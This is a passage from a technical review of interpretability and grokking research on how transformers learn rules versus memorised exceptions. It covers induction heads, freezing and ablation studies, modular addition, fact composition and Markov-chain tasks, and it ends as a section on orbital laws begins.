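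An early test used modular addition, mostly in fully connected networks with two layers. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks on half of the addition table, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorised the wrong answers and still added correctly on test pairs. With enough weight decay, it gave the true sums even for the mislabelled examples. In Cheng and Lippl's theory, by contrast, a penalty can cause errors on regular pairs while the exception survives. One likely reason for the difference is that Doshi and colleagues' networks could change their features. Weight decay turned units that stored single answers into units that helped with the addition.

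*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found that small transformers memorised exceptions by overriding a rule they still computed. The team trained a four-layer model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The model first gave the correct sums even for these examples and memorised the wrong answers later. It still computed the correct sums internally after that. Just before the last layer, the team could read off the correct first digit in about half of these cases and the wrong one in only about a tenth. After the last layer, the wrong digit had replaced the correct one almost everywhere. Training had slightly changed existing units in the feed-forward layers. When the team restored those units' earlier activity, the memorised answers largely disappeared, while ordinary sums were almost unaffected.

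In the kernel model, the stored response depends only on the exact pair, whereas the transformers' memorised responses depended more on the computation of the rule. In a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state. This also damaged its recall of memorised wrong answers, although a lookup table would not need the mentor's identity to return them. Cheng and Lippl suggest that better learners might process rules and exceptions separately, as architectures with a separate lookup memory do.

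The ranking also appears in transformers, but only under some training conditions. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained two-layer transformers on seven images whose order had no exceptions. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the model stored it in its weights as a ranking and answered untrained pairs correctly. However, each pair arrived as a single token, so attention did not have to combine the two images. When the order changed with every prompt, the model instead used induction heads to find the matching comparison and copy its answer. It failed on untrained pairs, except those that included the first or last image, and adding feed-forward layers didn't help. After pretraining on linear regression problems in the prompt, the same architecture did rank the images, so the earlier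 failure came from its training, not from a limit of the architecture.

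## Experiments that freeze or remove attention and feed-forward layers

The kernel theories do not establish which parts of a transformer apply a rule and which store its exceptions. Researchers have investigated this by freezing a part before training, or removing it afterwards, and testing what the network can still do. Many of these experiments involve induction heads, the best-understood example of attention applying a rule.

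### How an induction head works

Take the string A B C A. An induction head predicts B, because B came after A the first time. This takes two attention layers. In the first, a head at each position attends to the position before it and copies that token into its own vector:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Previous token, added by the first layer | none | A | B | C |

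In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token and each key from the information about the previous token that the first layer added at that position. The query at position 4 comes from A, so it matches only the key at position 2, where the previous token is A. If this match scores 5 and the other positions score 0, the softmax gives position 2 about 98% of the attention. The head then copies the token at position 2, which raises the score of B as the next token.

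*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one ordinary layer isn't enough to form an induction head, which continues the sequence A B … A with B, because B and the second A share no information at first. Feed-forward layers aren't necessary, and the transformer in that study had none.

An induction head matches and copies tokens without relying on which tokens usually follow each other in the training data. It can therefore also complete random strings, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

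### Freezing parts before training

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained four versions of a transformer based on Meta's Llama models. The first was fully trainable. The second froze the query and key matrices W_Q and W_K at their random starting values, and the third froze the feed-forward layers at theirs. The fourth replaced the attention weights αᵢⱼ with random constants Mᵢⱼ, so the mix of positions that each position received did not depend on the input.

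Attention scores can still change during training when W_Q and W_K are frozen, because the scores also depend on the vectors that these matrices multiply. Training can change those vectors through the embeddings, the value matrices and the feed-forward layers. Attention stops responding to the input only when the mixing weights themselves are fixed.

Two of the tasks require induction heads. In the retrieval task, the network is given up to 30 key-value pairs and must then return the value for one of the keys. The k-hop task repeats the induction step up to 16 times. For example, the string a d c a d a ends in a. The token d follows the previous a, and c follows the earlier d, so the two-hop answer is c. Another task tests pure memorisation of 262,144 keys, each with a random value from 1 to 512.

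| | Standard | Frozen feed-forward | Frozen query-key | Fixed mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-hop accuracy | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval accuracy | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Loss on Wikipedia articles | 2.78 | not reported | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on educational web text | 3.05 | not reported | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Share of random pairs memorised | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Bits stored per trainable weight | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

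On retrieval, the fixed mix did no better than picking a value from the prompt at random, which would be right about 13% of the time. The network with frozen query and key matrices solved the task with an induction head. Dong and colleagues found a first-layer head that attended to the previous token and a second-layer head that attended to the right value.

They conclude that the architecture has a built-in bias towards forming such circuits. This fits the proof that even random attention heads respond to repeated symbols. The experiment shows that induction heads don't require trained query and key matrices. However, the optimiser still trained everything else in the network, so the experiment doesn't separate the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's.

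The language-modelling losses are natural logarithms, so small differences in loss can mean sizeable differences in perplexity. Freezing the query and key matrices raised perplexity by about 12% on the web text and 34% on the Wikipedia articles. The fixed mix did much worse on both datasets.

The last row of the table shows bits stored per trainable weight, because the networks differ in how many they have. Each random value is worth log₂ 512 = 9 bits, so the network with frozen query and key matrices stored 0.69 × 9 × 262,144 bits in 724,352 trainable weights, or 2.25 bits per weight. Freezing the feed-forward layers halved the number of trainable weights, and each remaining weight also stored far less. Comparing networks per weight is reasonable because capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, as *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*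 (2024) found. The standard network's 2.98 bits per weight may underestimate its capacity, since it memorised every pair. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) found about 2 bits per weight in larger-scale experiments.

Trainable attention also contributed to memorisation. The query and key matrices hold only about 8% of the standard network's weights, but freezing them left 31% of the pairs unlearned. Dong and colleagues therefore attribute memorisation to both attention and the feed-forward layers, with the feed-forward layers contributing more.

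Feed-forward layers can also learn rules. With the fixed mix, a network trained on 50,000 sums of ten-digit numbers got all 4,000 new sums right, slightly more than the standard network. Each digit always has the same position, so the network doesn't need to learn where to find it. The network also matched the standard one at judging whether parentheses balance and whether a review is positive. Trainable attention adds the ability to choose where to take information from, based on the content of the input.

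A frozen network can also fail for reasons unrelated to the role of the frozen part. In an earlier design, Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings and the output layer. On ten-digit addition, this design scored 100% with two layers but 23% with 16, while the fixed mix scored 100% at both depths. Dong and colleagues found that in the earlier design, the vectors of different tokens became more alike as the network got deeper. They had chosen the random constants of the fixed mix to avoid this.

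### Common word pairs and relations in context

After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a safe guess because it often follows "to". If Mary appeared earlier in the text, "Mary" may be a better guess. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) uses a small task in which a transformer has to learn both kinds of prediction.

Each sequence has 256 characters and its own correct answer y. A trigger character q appears several times. The character after each q is y with probability 1 − α, or a noise token τ with probability α = 0.5. The sequence ends with q, and the network has to predict what comes next. The pair "q, τ" is the same in all sequences, like "to the", but y changes between sequences, so the network has to find it in the context.

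A trained two-layer transformer predicted τ about half the time, as it should. With the second feed-forward layer removed, it gave the correct answer y with a probability of about 0.98. That layer had learned the common pair, q followed by τ, while the second attention layer had learned to attend to places where y follows q and ignore those where τ does. The transformer learned the common pair within the first few training steps and the induction head more slowly.

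To explain this order, Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified network with one attention layer next to one linear feed-forward layer, starting from zero weights. They calculated how far the first gradient step raises the score of τ above that of every other token. With m training sequences of length T and N ordinary tokens, and leaving out step sizes and constants, the result is

feed-forward layer: α, with an error of order √(log N / m)

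attention layer: α/N, with an error of order √((1/(TN) + 1/N²) log N / m) + log N / m

The feed-forward layer reads only the last token, which is always q, so every training sequence that ends in τ pushes its weights in the same direction. A few sequences are enough for this signal to stand out. Attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence, so each token makes up about 1/N of the average. This makes the signal N times weaker, and random variation between sequences hides it unless m grows at least in proportion to N.

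Once the feed-forward layer predicts τ, the gradient for attention changes. Chen and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the next step raises the attention scores of positions after q, and more so where the token is y than where it is τ. Both proofs cover only single steps in the simplified network, but the two-layer transformer in the experiment behaved the same way.

A similar order appears in Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints from throughout training. The one-billion-weight model began to predict "the" after about ten training steps, but needed about 2,000 to prefer the right name in sentences like the one about Mary. Chen and colleagues applied LASER, a method that keeps only the largest singular values of chosen feed-forward matrices. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", this lowered the probability of "the" from 0.50 to 0.03 and raised that of "Spain"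 from 0.08 to 0.30.

Whether this example counts as reasoning from context depends on how the term is defined. Chen and colleagues count "Spain" as reasoning from context because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". But the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model must have stored it somewhere in its weights.

On school mathematics problems, LASER raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With eight examples, it made no real difference to Phi-3 and lowered the accuracy of the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 from 56.0% to 53.8%. The parts LASER removes evidently do more than introduce distracting common words.

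### Storage in attention and recall through it

Attention can store facts without feed-forward layers. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, proved that a single attention layer with H heads of dimension d_h, and embeddings of dimension d, can memorise at least H·d_h + d arbitrary associations. With 20 heads of dimension 10 and embeddings of dimension 10, this lower bound is 210 associations. Trained networks stored more than the bound.

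Dana and colleagues also compared an attention-only network with one that had a single head and a feed-forward layer. At equal size, the attention-only network memorised more. They think this is because the feed-forward layer is harder to optimise and training had not brought it to its full potential. They still expect feed-forward layers to store more when training is not the limit, as in large language models.

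*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) reports the opposite result on a different task. On simple three-token facts, an attention-only network reached a loss of 5.59, compared with an optimum of 0.80. A network with a feed-forward layer came within 0.01 of the optimum, even when its attention only averaged all the tokens. Averaging no longer worked when each fact was surrounded by irrelevant context, and the network then needed attention that could pick out the subject.

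Such disagreements can arise because the architecture permits both arrangements. For a recall task with R relations, such as "capital of", Ravfogel and colleagues built one solution with uniform attention and a feed-forward network, and another with R attention heads and no feed-forward layer.

Some evidence suggests that language models store memorised text in attention. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, bypassed attention in one layer at a time by making every position attend only to itself. They tested six models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights on passages that the models could recite from training. Bypassing attention in an early layer made the models incoherent. Bypassing it in a layer in the last quarter of the model greatly reduced recitation and barely changed benchmark scores. The effect was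 weaker in larger models.

Menta and colleagues conclude that late attention layers are mainly responsible for memorisation, but recitation is also unusually easy to disrupt. If a change leaves each token with a 98% chance of being right, the model will recite a 32-token passage without error only about 52% of the time, while its score on a multiple-choice benchmark may barely change. The team did not run the same test on feed-forward layers, so the results don't show that attention matters more.

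In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) took a partly trained Pythia model with 160 million weights, froze parts of it, and trained the rest on data that included new passages. When a passage appeared once every 10,000 examples, a model with frozen attention heads learned to recite 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a fully trainable model. They conclude that feed-forward layers are necessary for memorising text, while attention can largely reuse what it has already learned. When passages appeared once every 50,000 examples, training either part alone was not enough. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the feed-forward layers contain about twice as many weights as the attention heads.

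The two experiments are compatible if feed-forward layers store the passages and late attention layers carry the stored information. Bypassing attention would then prevent recitation without erasing the passage. Recitation also isn't pure lookup, since a control model that had never seen the passages predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens correctly because they were likely continuations.

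### What removing a part can show

If removing part of a trained network destroys an ability, the network, as trained, needed that part, though the part isn't necessarily the only cause of the ability. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the 1% and 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads from large language models, and concluded that these heads are essential for learning from examples in the prompt. In three of the small models tested in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head impaired copying, but removing the adjacent feed-forward layer impaired it about as much or more.

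Other parts of a model can also take over from the ones removed. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type of induction head, which copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they removed the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. A test only for exact copies would have missed this remaining ability.

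Replacing a part can give more specific evidence than removing it. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes training a transformer around a feed-forward layer that contains a known set of facts, then swapping in a layer with different facts. If the answers change to match the new facts, the transformer was retrieving facts from that layer rather than memorising them in its attention weights.

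These tests on trained networks cannot establish a bias during learning, because a trained network contains only the solution that training reached. In the noisy recall task, for example, removing the feed-forward layer from the trained transformer also removed the pair "q, τ". But when Chen and colleagues trained a transformer without feed-forward layers, it still learned the pair and stored it in a value matrix, in a direction with a small singular value.

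Induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also get much better at using their context. Olsson and colleagues suspected that the heads drive in-context learning in general. To test this, they trained models with an architecture altered so that induction heads could form more easily. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

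Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on ordinary text but left out the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted. After 5,000 steps, the model completed repeated random strings with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

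The model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". It averaged 19.5% accuracy across 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the normal model. On prompts whose examples did not contain the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. It started to learn these tasks at about the same point in training as the normal model, without the usual sudden formation of induction heads.

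The altered model still had some weak induction heads, which may have helped a little, and the main comparison used one training run of each kind. But both models had the same architecture and optimiser, and only one became good at copying. The architecture makes induction heads easy to form, but their strength in language models depends heavily on how often ordinary text repeats itself and on a training objective that rewards predicting those repetitions.

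## Experiments on when training moves from a lookup table to a rule

Induction heads form early in training, but a network can also change its solution much later. Power and colleagues found in experiments on modular arithmetic that test accuracy could stay low long after a network had memorised its training data, then jump to nearly 100%. They called this grokking. Later studies tracked networks during this change, and some found the opposite change, from a rule to a lookup table.

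### How a small transformer learns to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out which rule such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but it needed about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to learn to add new pairs.

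The trained network adds by rotation. Its embeddings place each number a on a circle at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, and store the sine and cosine of that angle. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two inputs with the standard identities

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

The output matrices then give each possible answer c the score

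score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at an angle of zero or any number of full turns, so the right answer gets the highest score even when the sum passes 113, without a separate step to subtract 113. With a single circle, the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

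Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The network had therefore learned the rule behind the table, which is adding positions on a cycle.

The network moved from memorising to using the rule more gradually than the jump in test accuracy suggests. The team deleted the five frequencies at many points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. During the first 1,400 epochs, the network fitted these pairs without using the frequencies, so it was memorising. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, deleting the frequencies raised the loss more and more, which means that the network was relying increasingly on the rule, although the test loss hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only after that, while weight decay was removing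 what remained of the stored answers.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the change from a lookup table to a rule by the size of the weights each solution needs. Larger output scores lower the loss even after every training answer is right, but weight decay penalises the larger weights they usually require. The paper calls a solution efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. Training gradually strengthens the more efficient solution and weakens the other, even if the network learned the less efficient one first.

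A lookup table needs larger weights for every example it stores, while a rule needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. Above some critical amount of data, the rule should therefore be more efficient. The team confirmed this difference in weights by training networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. As the data set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that had learned to add did not.

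The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule. Varma and colleagues trained a network on the whole addition table, then continued training it on a small part of the table. Below a critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, even though every remaining example fit the rule. The critical size was the same at every strength of weight decay, which the theory predicts because the strength affects both solutions alike. Near the critical size, a few of 200 networks learned a mixture of rule and table, and one of them reached 83% test accuracy.

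This account doesn't explain why networks learn the rule more slowly than the table. It also relies on weight decay. Power and colleagues had seen grokking without weight decay, although Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also pushes weights to be smaller, though less strongly, which adds to the effect of weight decay. Musat's later theory is similar and describes grokking as a slow search for smaller weights among those that already fit the training data, according to *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026).

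### How much of this depends on the transformer

Networks without attention find similar solutions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses how a two-layer fully connected network learns to add numbers by representing them as angles on circles. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a small set of Fourier frequencies in a recurrent network.

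*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* found that the delay between fitting the training pairs and solving the test pairs was also similar, averaging 50,800 steps for transformers and 45,600 for fully connected networks, a ratio of 1.11. An earlier comparison had put the ratio at 2.18, mainly because the transformer's learning rate and weight decay were poorly chosen. The new comparison still used a different optimiser for each architecture, so it shows that both can grok at about the same speed when each is well tuned, but it does not show that architecture makes no difference. Settings mattered far more than the choice between the two architectures. A fully connected network with four layers failed in all five runs, then succeeded in all five after the researchers widened it, tripled the learning rate and cut the weight decay to a quarter of its earlier value.

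In that study, the architecture of a fully connected network supplied one rule by itself, that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. The network adds the two embeddings together before processing them, so it gives the same answer for either order. Before it grokked, it scored 19.9% on the test pairs, far above the 1% expected from guessing, because it got right the fifth or so of test pairs whose reverse it had memorised.

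The architecture and optimiser also affect which version of the circular solution a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that one-layer transformers use far fewer frequencies than fully connected networks. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), changing the balance between gradient and weight decay for individual hidden units spread the circuit over nearly all the units, whereas ordinary training left 92 of them almost unused.

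### Moving layer normalisation

In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) give the most detailed evidence that a transformer's design affects grokking. They repeated Nanda and colleagues' experiment, whose transformer had no layer normalisation, and added layer normalisation at different places. The part of the network that receives a normalised vector can no longer use the vector's original length, but normalisation barely changes what the network can represent.

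| Inputs normalised | When the network solved the test pairs |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | Earliest |
| Feed-forward layer and attention | Second earliest |
| Attention (queries, keys and values) | Slightly earlier than with no normalisation |
| Attention, values only | Much earlier than with no normalisation, but later than with the feed-forward layer normalised |
| Attention, queries and keys only | Not within 10,000 epochs |

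The speed of memorising did not predict this order. In every placement the team checked for periodic structure, the embeddings ended up arranged on circles, so layer normalisation changed when the network learned the rule but not which rule it learned. Results were similar for three-layer transformers and for RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation.

Singh and colleagues trace the speed-up to the feed-forward layer. In the network without normalisation, they regularly measured what the training loss would be if every vector entering that layer had length 1. During memorisation, this change made the loss much higher, so the stored answers depended on the lengths of the vectors. The increase shrank as the network grokked. Normalising the feed-forward layer's input prevents this dependence from the start of training. Normalising the values has a similar effect because attention passes them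 to the feed-forward layer. The effect is weaker because the original embeddings also reach that layer through the residual connection.

Unlike values, queries and keys produce larger attention scores when they are longer, so a network can adjust their length to make attention sharper or more even. When the team normalised the queries and keys, attention became more concentrated. This is a disadvantage when adding two numbers, because the last position needs information from both. It would also explain why normalising all of attention's inputs made so little difference, since the loss from the queries and keys would offset the gain from the values. The team didn't alter the sharpness of attention separately, so this part of the explanation rests on a correlation.

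### The dispute over lazy and rich learning

Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking is a switch from "lazy" to "rich" learning. A lazy network fits its training data while its internal features hardly change, much like a kernel model that adjusts only an output layer, whereas a rich network learns new features. On this account, the network first memorises the training data using the random features it started with, then generalises once it develops better ones.

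They tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. A large α encourages lazy learning, because small changes in the weights are enough to fit the data. It also enlarges the gradient, so they divided the learning rate by α² to keep the steps comparable. Higher values of α delayed grokking.

Singh and colleagues object that this correction is right only for plain gradient descent on squared error. Transformers usually train with AdamW, which divides each gradient's running average m by a measure √v of its recent size. The constant then cancels by itself:

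αm / √(α²v) = m / √v

Dividing the learning rate by α² as well gives a network with α = 10 a hundredth of the normal learning rate. It also gets a hundredth of the weight decay, because common versions of AdamW multiply weight decay by the learning rate. Either change delays grokking. When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, the result reversed, and networks with a higher α generalised sooner.

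They also measured the features directly and found that these changed throughout training, even while the network was only memorising, so there was no lazy phase for the network to leave. This objection applies to transformers that learn modular addition with adaptive optimisers. Kumar and colleagues' account may still hold for networks trained with squared error and plain gradient descent.

### Comparing facts and chaining them

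*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studies rules that operate on stored facts, unlike modular addition, which has a single rule and no facts to look up. In one task, called composition, the model has to combine "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" to conclude when Barack's wife was born, without writing down the intermediate step.

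In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts, 20 random ones for each of 2,000 invented entities. The training data also included many two-step conclusions, all of which combined facts from the same 95% of the total. The model saw the remaining 5% only as individual facts.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted the training data but got at most 9.2% of new conclusions right, even when both facts came from the large group. With about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on conclusions from the large group approached 100%. It still failed on conclusions from the other 5% of facts after two million steps.

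The second task was comparison, such as deciding which of two people is older. The model again learned the ages of all 1,000 people but was trained on comparisons among only 90% of them. This time it also learned to compare the rest, after a long delay.

To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues replaced single internal vectors with vectors from other questions and checked whether the answer changed. For composition, the model uses its layers in sequence. The lower layers look up Barack's wife, and by the fifth layer the model has "Michelle". The upper layers then look up her year of birth, but they need their own copy of that fact. They store a copy only if the fact appeared in training as the second step of some conclusion. For other facts, the model still found the right intermediate person but failed at the second lookup.

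In the comparison task, the lower layers look up both ages at once, each at its own position in the input, and the upper layers only compare the results. Every fact is stored in one place, and the model retrieves a new person's age the same way as anyone else's.

This explanation suggests sharing weights between layers. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, both lookups could draw on the same store. The model began to solve compositions of facts from the small group, though much later in training than the other compositions. *Looped* models extend this idea by applying the same layers repeatedly. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), they can chain more steps than their training examples contained.

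Later experiments support this diagnosis. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that models could use facts missing from the training conclusions as a first step but not as a second. Changing the training data can also help. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* describes a model with an ordinary architecture that composed new facts after training with an identity bridge, the same kind of example that helped against the reversal curse. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a looped model, which improved but was not perfect, with a model from earlier work by Yao and colleagues, which reached almost 100% after being trained to write out the intermediate entity. Writing the entity down makes it part of the input, so the lower layers can do the second lookup too.

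Efficiency again explains the long delay. With 7.2 conclusions for every fact in the large group, a lookup table must store about 314,000 items, while the rule needs at most two copies of the 40,000 facts. Raising the ratio to 18 almost eliminated the delay, and the model reached 96.7% on new conclusions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities at the same ratio did not shorten the delay. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the make-up of the data matters more than its amount.

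A harder version of the comparison task produced the clearest sign of an explanatory relation. The training data left out some people's ages and gave only a small sample of comparisons between them and people of known age. The model learned to compare two people whose ages were never given with 99.3% accuracy. It also got most of these ages right when asked for them directly, so it had recovered the quantity that generated the comparisons.

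### How the variety of data selects a strategy

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes a task in which the rule can appear early and then disappear, whereas in the experiments above it appeared late and stayed. A two-layer transformer reads a sequence of states from one of K Markov chains and predicts the next state. Each chain has ten states and its own probabilities of moving from one state to another. The transformer can use one-point statistics, which are the frequencies of single states, or two-point statistics, which also include how often each state follows another.

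| | One-point statistics | Two-point statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise | Recognise the training chain by how often each state occurs, then recall its table | Recognise the training chain by its transitions, then recall its table |
| Generalise | Predict each state in proportion to its frequency so far | Predict whatever has followed the current state so far |

Only the generalising strategies work on new chains. Memorising gives better predictions on a familiar chain, because the model can recognise the chain from a short stretch of the sequence but needs a longer one to estimate all its transitions.

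Every network began by predicting from simple frequencies. What came next depended on K:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them, at first by their frequencies and later by their transitions.
- With between about 94 and 7,000, it suddenly learned the general two-point strategy, but with enough further training it memorised the chains after all.
- With more than about 7,000, it should keep the general strategy indefinitely. The researchers estimated this threshold by extrapolation.

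These thresholds have different causes. At the lower one, the strategies compete during training, and whichever predicts better at first receives more of the gradient and holds the other back. The general strategy takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. With 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random starting weights either generalised early or did not generalise at all within 50,000 steps. Slowing down the general strategy's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was reading, which makes memorising faster, raised the threshold tenfold.

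The upper threshold reflects how many chains the memorising strategy can handle. In a simplified model of that strategy, removing one hidden layer from the second feed-forward block cut this number to a tenth.

The circuits also differ. The general two-point strategy uses an induction head that averages over all its matches. In the memorising strategy, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the last feed-forward block computes a prediction from this average and the current state. The average identifies the chain. When the researchers took the average from a sequence of chain B and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence of chain A, the network predicted according to B's table.

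The researchers also forced the second attention layer to average evenly, which makes an induction head impossible. With wide enough vectors and enough different chains, the network still learned to generalise, using the circuit that otherwise memorises. This is a counterexample to the idea that attention generalises and feed-forward layers memorise.

These results reverse the usual order of grokking. Adding on circles fits the training data as well as a table does and needs smaller weights, so the network eventually settles on it. In the Markov task, the stored tables reach a lower training loss than the rule, so with enough capacity and time the network moves to them. Weight decay may also affect which solution the network ends up with here. Varma and colleagues mention a related study in which learning through induction heads later faded without weight decay but remained strong with it.

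### Learning from weights and from the prompt

The same network can generalise differently depending on whether its information comes from its context or its weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* distinguishes applying a rule from comparing with examples. Suppose a mushroom has the one mark that identifies a poisonous species but otherwise looks like an edible one. Someone applying the rule will call it poisonous, while someone going by overall resemblance will call it edible.

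Transformers trained on small artificial data sets mostly followed rules when they had learned the examples in training, but mostly relied on similarity to the examples when these were in the prompt. Language models trained on ordinary text largely followed rules even when the examples were in the prompt, and larger models did so more. The researchers suspected that models learn this behaviour from language because a few features often determine the answer. In a controlled test, training transformers on data with this structure made them follow rules more often when the examples were in the prompt. The architecture therefore permits both behaviours, and the training data influence which one appears.

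### Small models that extrapolate and larger ones that memorise

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, report that larger transformers can be less likely to learn a rule. They trained models of four sizes to add and subtract single digits, leaving only 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5 out of the training data. The smallest model, with about 1,460 weights, solved these four problems in all 40 attempts. The models with 5,260, 19,940 and 10.6 million weights solved none of them, although they got every other problem right. On a list of 50 capital cities, the smallest model scored only 8.2%, while the others scored 100%. When the researchers trained the models on both tasks together, none solved the four missing problems.

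The smallest model had not learned to add in general. It got 0% of new sums and 4.75% of new differences right on problems with numbers up to 19. Barron and White call its success narrow extrapolation. Only four problems were missing, and a model could fill those gaps from neighbouring entries without knowing how to add.

Size alone can't explain why the larger models failed. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had about 150 times as many weights as Barron and White's smallest model, and it learned modular addition from 30% of the possible problems. The efficiency theory suggests that the larger models may have failed because there are only 200 single-digit problems. Varma and colleagues warn that when there are few possible inputs, even training on all of them may not make a rule more efficient than a lookup table.

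Barron and White also trained their largest model for 1.5 million steps to see whether it would grok, but it did not. This was a weak test, because the learning rate was so low that weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight by at most 14% over the whole run. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, 10,000 steps of weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight more than 20,000-fold.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares how long transformers of different sizes take to memorise modular arithmetic and how long they take to generalise. Grokking, in which a model memorises the data first and finds the rule later, begins at roughly the size where memorising becomes faster than generalising. Smaller models can generalise without delay, even when they have enough capacity to memorise the data.

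These results are consistent with the success of very large language models, because their training data have grown along with them. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model with ten billion weights can store about 20 billion bits, while the training text of such models runs to trillions of tokens. They can't memorise most of that text, so they are closer to the Markov networks with many chains than to a model with 196 sums and differences to learn. They can still memorise passages that recur often.

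But larger models don't learn every rule that smaller ones miss. In Wang and colleagues' composition task, larger models needed fewer training steps but generalised no further. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) cites a similar result from 2024, in which large language models of every size were less accurate on two-step questions than on one-step questions.

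## Whether transformers learn physical laws from planetary orbits

Two different rules predict the same planetary positions, but only one of them explains the motion. This differs from modular addition, where the rule that predicts the table's entries is also the one that generated them. Researchers have therefore used simulated planets to find out which orbital rule a transformer learns.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

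Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If the sun is at the origin, a planet at distance r and angle θ satisfies

1/r = α + β cos θ + γ sin θ

Three observed positions are enough to solve for α, β and γ. These constants, together with Kepler's law for the planet's speed along the curve, give all its later positions. This method is a rule because it works for any planet with one sun, but it fails for a planet with two suns, whose path is generally not an ellipse.

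According to Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, a sun of mass m₂ pulls a planet of mass m₁ with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant. If x is the planet's position, its acceleration is a = −Gm₂x/r³. For a short time step Δt, its next position is then approximately

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

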